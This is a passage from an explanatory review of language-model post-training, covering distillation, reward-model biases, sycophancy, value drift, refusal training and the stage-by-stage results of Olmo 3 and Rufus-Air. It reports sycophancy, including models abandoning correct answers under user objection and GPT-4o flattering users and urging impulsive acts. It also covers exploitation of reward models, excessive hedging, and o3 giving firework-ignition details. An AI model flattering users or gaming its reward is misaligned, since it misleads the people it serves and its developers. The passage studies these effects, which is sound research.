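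On-policy distillation, another method without a preference judge, became popular in 2025 and 2026. The student model writes an answer, as in reinforcement learning, but the feedback comes from the probability a teacher model gives each token. A token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes the token less probable. A long answer therefore receives thousands of corrections, whereas a reward model gives it a single score. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's answers, which do not show it how to recover from its own mistakes. Some developers now train several specialist models with SFT and reinforcement learning, then combine them with on-policy distillation. Lambert counts nine such specialists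 for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. The student and its teachers normally have to share a tokenizer, so the method is most practical within one company's family of models.

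## What preference training changes: tone, agreement and values

The evidence supports the common view that preference training gives a model its tone. The training can also make a model invent fewer facts or give in to users more often. It usually changes a model's stances on moral and political questions less than the word "alignment" suggests.

### What RLHF added to InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the smaller model had gone through OpenAI's whole procedure, including supervised finetuning.

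Among full-size models, contractors rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT model, and finally the model with both SFT and RLHF. They preferred this last model 85 per cent of the time when comparing it with plain GPT-3. SFT and RLHF each improved the ratings, and together they took less than 2 per cent of the computation used for GPT-3's pretraining.

Some of the gains went beyond tone. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also wrote about 25 per cent fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased on two tests of stereotypes. The SFT model was less toxic than either, though perhaps only because its answers were short or broken.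 The InstructGPT models became the default for OpenAI's customers in January 2022, according to the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

The contractors' preferences also introduced a new fault, excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. OpenAI suspected that its own instructions were partly to blame, because they told contractors to reward humility about what the model knows. The "human preferences" used in training were therefore those of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed OpenAI's guidelines and judged answers to its customers' prompts. Other contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT by similar margins, but they also followed OpenAI's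 guidelines.

### Length, lists and confidence

Judges' tastes can enter a model through features that are easy to detect, such as length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-weight LLaMA models on three preference datasets and sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, the reward should have risen within each bin. The rise within bins accounted for 2 per cent of the total gain in reward on general questions, 27 per cent in dialogue and 53 per cent on technical questions, and longer answers accounted for the rest.

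Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer was to a target length. A panel of language-model judges compared the trained models with the SFT model they had started from:

| Setting | PPO with reward model: win rate (%) | PPO with length score: win rate (%) | Longest of eight SFT answers: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58 | 56 | 48 |
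| Technical questions | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Dialogue | 63 | 64 | 52 |

Training on the length score worked about as well as training on the reward model, but length alone doesn't explain the judges' preferences. On general questions, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and beat the SFT model. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave a higher average, 141 tokens, but did not beat the SFT model. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty explains this, because repetitive padding is improbable under the reference model and the penalty therefore pushes the model to lengthen its answers with description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53 per cent on general questions and 51 per cent in dialogue.

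Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and wordier versions of about 480. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

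Lists and technical language have similar effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while changing the rest of the content as little as possible. They tested reward models and general language models on the resulting pairs and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs. Reward models differed from people on only about 15 per cent of the pairs that tested structure, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. People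 mostly shared the reward models' preference for lists, but the preference for jargon was mostly an error, perhaps learned from the slight imbalance in the data.

Confidence has an especially large effect on reward models' scores. Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 per cent. A model trained on such scores would learn to sound certain, whereas InstructGPT hedged too much. Preference training therefore has no fixed effect on tone. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that votes from chatbot arenas, where users compare two models' answers, showed no preference for polite answers, while the other datasets did.

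Some of these biases are easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes before the final score) over hedged answers and over plain ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. The same procedure reduced the length bias, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by less than one percentage point. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also affecting agreement with those who were right or causing other problems.

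### How a slight taste for agreement grows

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. To test reward models for it, Fein and colleagues chose questions on which each model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the models scored the answer that agreed with the user highest in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.

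Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when a developer trains against such a reward. Suppose a user states something false, and the reference model agrees with probability $p$ and otherwise corrects the user. The best policy for the RLHF objective reweights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones, the probability of agreeing changes by

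$$p' - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0.$$

Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$.

For example, suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, its reward is 0.5 higher than the other answer's. If the reference model agrees with the false statement in 20 per cent of its answers, training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises this to 40 per cent, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 97 per cent, far above the judges' 62 per cent.

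The factor $p(1-p)$ is small for a model that almost never agrees with the false statement, so such a model should change little. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely unaffected, but this holds only when the KL penalty is strong. A model that agrees 1 per cent of the time would reach 2.7 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$ but 60 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$. Because the averages are of exponentials, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if the typical agreeing answer scores below the typical correction.

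In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common, and behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to keep sycophancy at its level before preference training. The resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF, measured by KL divergence, of all policies that meet this condition. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is easier for arithmetic than for a user's account of a quarrel.

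### Olmo 3: sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

A model can also become more sycophantic even when its preference data do not favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces this in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released its preference data and a checkpoint from each stage. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand for an immediate correction. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer in 12 per cent of cases after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the final stage, RLVR.

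The DPO data consisted mainly of two sets of 125,000 pairs. For one set, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The other set used "delta learning", which needs no judge. A strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred answer, and a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Blank and colleagues trained a new model on each set. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase in sycophancy, while the delta-learning pairs alone raised sycophancy to 35 per cent. When they swapped the labels so that the weak model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

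Their explanation follows from the DPO loss, which trains on the difference between preferred and rejected answers. If model $C$ writes all the preferred answers and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to answer $y$. DPO then makes the student more like $C$ and less like $R$, including in ways that no single pair of answers shows. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 more students trained with different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates.

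The data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6 per cent of the time, so a bias towards agreement in the labels can't explain the increase in sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to sycophancy made little difference. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, whereas six other losses that contrast two kinds of answer produced at least as large an increase as DPO.

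There is strong evidence that pairing these two models caused the increase. It is less clear that the sycophancy gap between them was the cause, because the more sycophantic teachers were usually also larger and more capable, and another difference related to size could be responsible. The test also counts any switch from a correct answer as sycophancy, even if the user has said that a textbook disagrees, which gives the model some reason to reconsider.

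DPO does not always make a model more sycophantic. Tülu 3, whose developers used only judged pairs, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When Blank and colleagues repeated the stage with delta-learning pairs, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. They recommend pairing answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge choose from a large pool. The models they trained all had 7 or 8 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

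### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is OpenAI's 24–25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. This and the other changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy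 in check.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' approval was a poor safeguard because the same kind of judgement had helped cause the problem.

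On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. Still, a reward that measures whether users like an answer can make a model worse at helping them, and a developer may need another signal to counteract it.

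### Where a model's stances come from

If preference training sets a model's values, its answers to contested questions should change mainly at that stage. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion weights. At many checkpoints, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The paper uses the average of these probabilities to measure a model's values, though this only captures the stances expressed in its answers.

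SFT changed these stances quickly. Training the 3-billion-weight Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The models learned these stances from the data, in which 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers normally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions and don't intend to teach it political views.

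Bhatia and colleagues then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO, using two popular preference datasets. They conclude that the stances barely moved, which is true of most of their results. But on climate change, support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO.

The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style or length and seldom in stance. To test whether this explained why the models' stances changed so little, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for a position and one against it. DPO on these pairs moved the Llama model's stance on immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported immigration. When the preferred answers opposed it, a stance that was rare after SFT, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO had a smaller effect, and PPO had almost none until Bhatia and colleagues weakened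 its KL penalty.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models. It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT, then compared them with the released models, which had also had reinforcement learning. Both scored similarly on moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating in a programming task. The result surprised the team, which warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

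These results contradict the claim that a model acquires its values at the alignment stage, at least for stances and the kinds of safety behaviour tested. Preference judgements can still matter, because SFT data can reflect someone else's preference training. WildChat's neutral answers came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so a developer who uses them for SFT copies some of OpenAI's choices. The effect of each stage depends mainly on the contrasts and examples in its data. A developer who wants to change a model's stance on a topic through preference training has to check the SFT data first, then use preference pairs that differ on that topic.

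### From refusals to safe completions

Refusals more clearly result from deliberate training. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when asked for toxic text, it wrote much more of it than GPT-3 did. OpenAI later trained models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse.

Refusal training works for obviously harmful requests but not for those whose purpose could be innocent or harmful. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the exact current, battery type and wiring needed to ignite a firework composition. The user might be preparing a display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, treated the request as innocent and supplied the calculation.

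For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI changed the reward to depend on the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Training penalizes answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. It rewards safe answers for being helpful, whether they do what the user asked or explain a refusal and offer a safe alternative. When asked for firework specifications, GPT-5 declined to give them, referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

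OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, and that its unsafe answers were less severe. A graded penalty should reduce severity, whereas refusal training does not reward a model for limiting harmful detail once it complies. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but OpenAI says controlled experiments also favoured the new method, especially for requests with an unclear purpose. However, OpenAI measured helpfulness only on safe answers, so the comparison leaves out any useful help that o3 may have given legitimate users, such as a licensed pyrotechnician, in answers that broke the policy.

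This kind of training makes a model follow its developer's policy, which may differ from what users or hired judges would choose. It also isn't limited to the preference stage, since models can learn from SFT examples to refuse requests.

### Less varied answers

Preference training can also make answers more alike, as the formula for the best policy shows. Suppose a model writes poems in five styles, each 20 per cent of the time, and judges prefer the first style to any other in 73 per cent of comparisons, about the rate at which OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other. The first style's reward is then about 1 point higher than the others'. With $\beta = 0.5$, its share rises to 65 per cent, and the chance that two users get poems in the same style rises from 20 to 45 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, almost every poem is in the first style, although judges preferred the other style in more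 than a quarter of comparisons.

Experiments support this. Bhatia and colleagues cite 2024 work by O'Mahony and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He on how preference training reduces the variety of words and ideas in models' answers. In Bhatia and colleagues' own DPO run, opinions also became less varied, since support for one stance rose 53 points and left little room for others.

Much of the lost variety was arguably worthless. GPT-3's answers to a request included lists of further requests and other irrelevant text, and a model that has stopped writing these is less varied but more useful. The formula partly supports this argument, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Variety therefore falls only where the reward model scores answers differently, which is a loss if the scores reflect taste rather than quality. Preference training also isn't the only cause,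 since SFT on WildChat had already made neutral answers much more common.

A developer can also vary one model's behaviour between users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* proposes models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups, since no single model can satisfy everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. But a model that adapts to a user's preferences can also end up agreeing with the user's mistakes. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made its sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

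## What each stage added in two openly documented models

Most developers publish only a finished model, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced which ability. Two projects, Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air, have published scores from intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the open model that gave in to users' objections much more often after DPO in Blank and colleagues' tests. A team at Amazon documented Rufus-Air in September 2026.

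### The three stages of Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

For the Instruct models, SFT uses about 2.15 million prompts with answers. They include everyday conversations, mathematics, code, science, safety, instructions with checkable constraints, and about 228,000 examples of calls to outside tools. This stage starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which has already trained on more than two million examples of long reasoning, rather than from the base model. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, starting from this checkpoint raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, and the answers stayed short.

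The DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs and is meant to improve both ability and everyday usefulness. These include the delta-learning pairs, the pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The preferred answers tended to be longer, so Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat pairs to limit the length difference to 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores at the DPO stage, but the team preferred the shorter answers, and the model ended up better after reinforcement learning.

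The last stage uses about 172,000 prompts in mathematics, code, exact instruction following and general chat. Programs check the answers in the first three areas, and a judge model scores the chat answers, so the term "verifiable rewards" describes only part of the stage.

These are selected scores for the larger Instruct model, released as Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
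|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar constraints) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
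| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Preference training with DPO changed more than the model's manner. It raised AlpacaEval by 27.5 points, but it also added 12.2 points on MATH and 14.2 on LiveCodeBench, more than RLVR added to those scores afterwards. RLVR's main contribution was on AIME, where the score more than doubled.

Safety was highest after SFT, even though it is the score one might most expect an "alignment" stage to improve. The SFT data already contained about 110,000 safety prompts, which probably left DPO little to add. Safety doesn't always fall at the DPO stage, however. In the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, it rose from 89.5 to 89.9 at that stage and then fell to 87.6.

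Some of the smaller changes may be noise. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of about 0.9 points on IFEval, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.25 on MATH. IFEval's fall of 0.4 points after DPO is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, but the gains on MATH are far too large to be explained by variation between evaluations.

The ten-point fall in the AlpacaEval score after RLVR is also too large. It resembles the trade-off between following constraints and chat quality that Pyatkin and colleagues found in Tülu 3. In a run on a 7-billion-weight Think model, training on constraints alone lowered the AlpacaEval score, but training on a mixture that included judged chat answers did not. The same kind of mixture evidently didn't prevent the fall in the 32-billion-weight Instruct model.

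### When imitation hurts and contrast helps

An experiment on the 7-billion-weight Think model is hard to reconcile with the usual view that SFT teaches abilities and preference training refines how the model uses them. Ettinger and colleagues started with a development checkpoint that had finished SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT, on the preferred answers from their DPO dataset, all written by Qwen3 32B, lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to train the same checkpoint to prefer those answers to ones by the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the average rose to 72.9. On AIME 2025, the checkpoint scored 58.8 before further training, 52.8 after more SFT, and 66.3 after DPO instead. However, DPO lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

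Their explanation is that imitating Qwen3 32B's answers had stopped being useful, perhaps because they were worse than those the model had already learned from. The contrast between the two answers in a pair could still help. If the better answer checks its algebra and the worse one doesn't, DPO can push the model towards more checking, even if the model already checks as often as the better answer does.

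Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had tested this idea by counting the sections with bold headings in a model's answers. A Llama model with 3 billion weights wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference brought the number down to 1.1, and pairs with three sections on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO had moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired answers, and far beyond either answer. This overshoot is a risk because nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop.

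The effect on general ability is smaller but more useful. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer, as the preferred one, with an answer from a 3-billion-weight model in the same family. SFT on the 8B model's own answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 64.3, even though the preferred answers were no better than what the model could already write.

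Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3. The original recipe used answers from models with up to 72 billion weights and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. They instead took every preferred answer from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and every rejected answer from one with 1.5 billion, without using a judge. The SFT checkpoint averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it on the original data raised the average to 63.0, and training it on the small-model pairs raised it to 63.4. When they later had GPT-4o judge the small-model pairs, it chose the larger model's answer 80.5 per cent of the time.

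Geng and colleagues also proved that contrast can work in this way for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Suppose a vector $\theta^*$ gives the correct classifications, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model's own vector and $\theta^*$. Under their assumptions about the data, the model's error rate is $\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. A student with $\alpha = 0.8$ is wrong about 20 per cent of the time, a teacher with $\alpha = 0.5$ is wrong 33 per cent of the time, and a worse teacher with $\alpha = 0.3$ is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A student that copied the better teacher perfectly would get worse. But if it learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's, its average update points in the direction

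$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the vectors of the better and worse teachers. The part of this direction that lies along $\theta^*$ is the difference between their cosines, $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. It is positive however bad the two teachers are, as long as one is better. The rest of the direction comes from the teachers' mistakes. With many dimensions, those mistakes usually have little to do with the student's own, so they do little harm at first, but a student that trains for too long will learn them.

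Olmo 3's scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles similarly stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 delta-learning preference pairs, and adding more sometimes lowered them. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned the amount of preference data.

A larger contrast isn't always better either. Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The benefit grew with the difference in rating up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-weight model with the 32- or 14-billion-weight one made the student worse. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the student's own, and both became less probable during training, so DPO may have been suppressing good behaviour.

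Ettinger and colleagues had a related problem when they updated the judged pairs by using better models to write the answers. Training on the new pairs gave an average score of 55.4, against 55.5 with the old OLMo 2 data, apparently because the rejected answers had become too good. Including weak models in the pool and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Delta-learning pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds of pairs together gave 60.4.

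There is strong evidence that a model can learn from contrast what it doesn't learn from imitation, but it is less certain why imitation failed in the Olmo experiment. Qwen3 32B, the model being imitated, averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks, well above the student, so the failure was not due to copying a weaker model. The change of subject may have contributed. Mathematics made up roughly 38 per cent of the prompts in the Think model's SFT data but only about 10 per cent of those in the DPO data, so further SFT on the DPO data could have weakened skills built up in the first round.

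### Leaving out a stage or changing its data

Ettinger and colleagues also tested what happens to the 7-billion-weight Think model without DPO or RLVR. The average covers ten benchmarks:

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average, RLVR alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, so their benefits mostly add up. On AIME 2025, however, either stage alone produced most of the improvement from using both. Only RLVR improved the IFEval score, and its data included direct practice for that benchmark.

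The figures in this comparison come from single evaluation runs, whereas the published stage scores for the 7-billion-weight models are averages of three runs. Judging by the standard deviations the team measured, random variation in evaluation would typically move a ten-benchmark average by only about 0.2 points. That estimate excludes variation between training runs, so training with each recipe again could change the 0.8-point gap between DPO and RLVR.

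The makeup of the SFT data can matter as much as an extra stage. To choose the mixture for the Instruct models, the team added one kind of data at a time to a base mixture of 100,000 examples and trained the older OLMo 2 on each mixture. Adding conversations from WildChat raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2. Adding instructions with checkable constraints raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered the score on a Python test from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding mathematics raised MATH from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval to 54.0. The team reports one score for each mixture and no repeat runs, so the smaller differences are unreliable. In a similar test for the Think models, each added dataset helped on at least one benchmark.

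Becker and colleagues compared SFT data with later stages more directly, using their method of removing claims that the base model can't recall. In the released 7-billion-weight Instruct model, DPO increased the number of supported claims and the number of refusals, and RLVR then raised the share of claims that were supported. But training the Olmo 3 base model with SFT alone on the edited answers gave a higher share than the released SFT, DPO or RLVR checkpoints, with a similar number of supported claims.

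### Rufus-Air: eight stages, with preference training last

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion weights, about 12 billion of which are active for each token. They finetuned it on nine million examples from 17 public datasets, then ran seven stages of reinforcement learning. The first three covered reasoning, programming contests and instruction following. The next three trained the model as an agent to use general tools, work in a computer terminal and search the web. The last was RLHF, using an existing open reward model instead of new human judgements.

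They chose the order mainly by how easily the model could exploit each reward. A program that compares a number with the right answer is hard to fool, so mathematics came early. A reward model's opinion of an open-ended answer is easier to exploit, and putting it last shortened the time the model had to learn how. The table gives the change on selected benchmarks for each stage:

| Stage | Benchmark | Before | After | Change |
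|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (compared with the public GLM-4.5-Air) | GPQA, science questions | 73.9 | 68.2 | −5.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 90.8 | +6.6 |
| Reasoning | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 | +5.3 |
| | AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 | −2.8 |
| Programming contests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 | +7.3 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | +14.0 |
| | Multi-challenge, long conversations | 31.1 | 55.8 | +24.7 |
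| General agent | Tau2-Retail, customer service | 74.0 | 83.8 | +9.8 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 65.6 | 67.8 | +2.2 |
| Search agent | BrowseComp, hard web searches | 34.2 | 37.2 | +3.0 |
| RLHF | Arena-Hard, difficult requests | 83.1 | 89.1 | +6.0 |
| | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | +14.4 |

The SFT rows don't measure what SFT added, because the "before" scores belong to the finished model that GLM's developers trained from the same base, partly with reinforcement learning. The rows do show that SFT on public data was enough to beat that model on AIME and on IFBench, where the SFT model scored 57.8 against 33.6. Chang and colleagues conclude that SFT builds abilities and isn't just a warm-up for reinforcement learning, but without scores for the base model they can't say how much it built.

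In each of the other stages, at least one target score rose. The fall on AIME after the reasoning stage is probably noise, because a year's contest has only 30 problems and two evaluations of the same SFT checkpoint differed by 4.6 points. The coding-agent stage produced a small gain on SWE-bench, but the final model scored 65.6, the same as before that stage. Nobody ran the test between the two later stages, so it is unclear which one was responsible for the drop.

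RLHF fits the usual picture of preference training much better here than DPO does in Olmo 3. It made the model's open-ended answers more appealing to a judge, while the mathematics and instruction-following scores that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The most likely reason for the contrast with Olmo 3 is the difference in data. Olmo's pairs included mathematics and code, written by models of very different ability. Chang and colleagues used about 76,000 conversational prompts from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and a reward model that they considered unable to judge complicated constraints. When they tried more varied prompts, scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

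### Data, method and order change together

Each stage in the Olmo table had different data as well as a different loss, and each started from the previous stage's model, so the table doesn't isolate the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR as methods. RLVR's 34.6-point gain on AIME, for example, could come partly from the method, the mathematics problems in its dataset, or the abilities that DPO had already strengthened. The experiment with Qwen3 32B's answers is more informative because both runs used the same starting model and preferred answers, although DPO also had the rejected answers as extra data.

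The stages rank differently in other models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B could recall information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times out of 400, the SFT checkpoint 58 times, the DPO checkpoint 49 and the final model 48. Nearly all the improvement came with SFT, but like the Olmo 3 scores, this comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

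The length of a stage also affects what it adds. Ettinger and colleagues first stopped reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-weight Think model after 750 steps, and later continued the same run to 2,300. Scores rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench and from 68.8 to 83.6 on safety, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval. In the first release, this stage had appeared to do little for safety. None of the datasets they list for it is specifically about safety.

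Developers also choose which checkpoint to keep, and that choice can inflate a stage's measured gain. Chang and colleagues ended the programming stage at step 33, where the LiveCodeBench score peaked, and then reported the stage's gain on LiveCodeBench. Ettinger and colleagues chose between checkpoints partly by talking to them, so some of their published scores are lower than the training could have produced. No single benchmark suite was run on Rufus-Air after all eight stages. Its score on long conversations rose by another ten points between the instruction-following stage and the final model, although none of the four stages in between targeted that skill. On GPQA, two evaluations of the same checkpoint gave 71.1 and 73.4, a difference nearly half as large as the reasoning stage's gain.

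To separate the effects, researchers have to train several versions of a model that differ in one respect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for political and social opinions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They took all the training questions from the same opinion surveys and controlled what share of the answers reflected each group's majority view. All five paths exaggerated the majority in the data, least when GRPO came last and more when DPO did. The choice of path made more difference than the choice of base model.

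## Does finetuning only bring out what pretraining taught?

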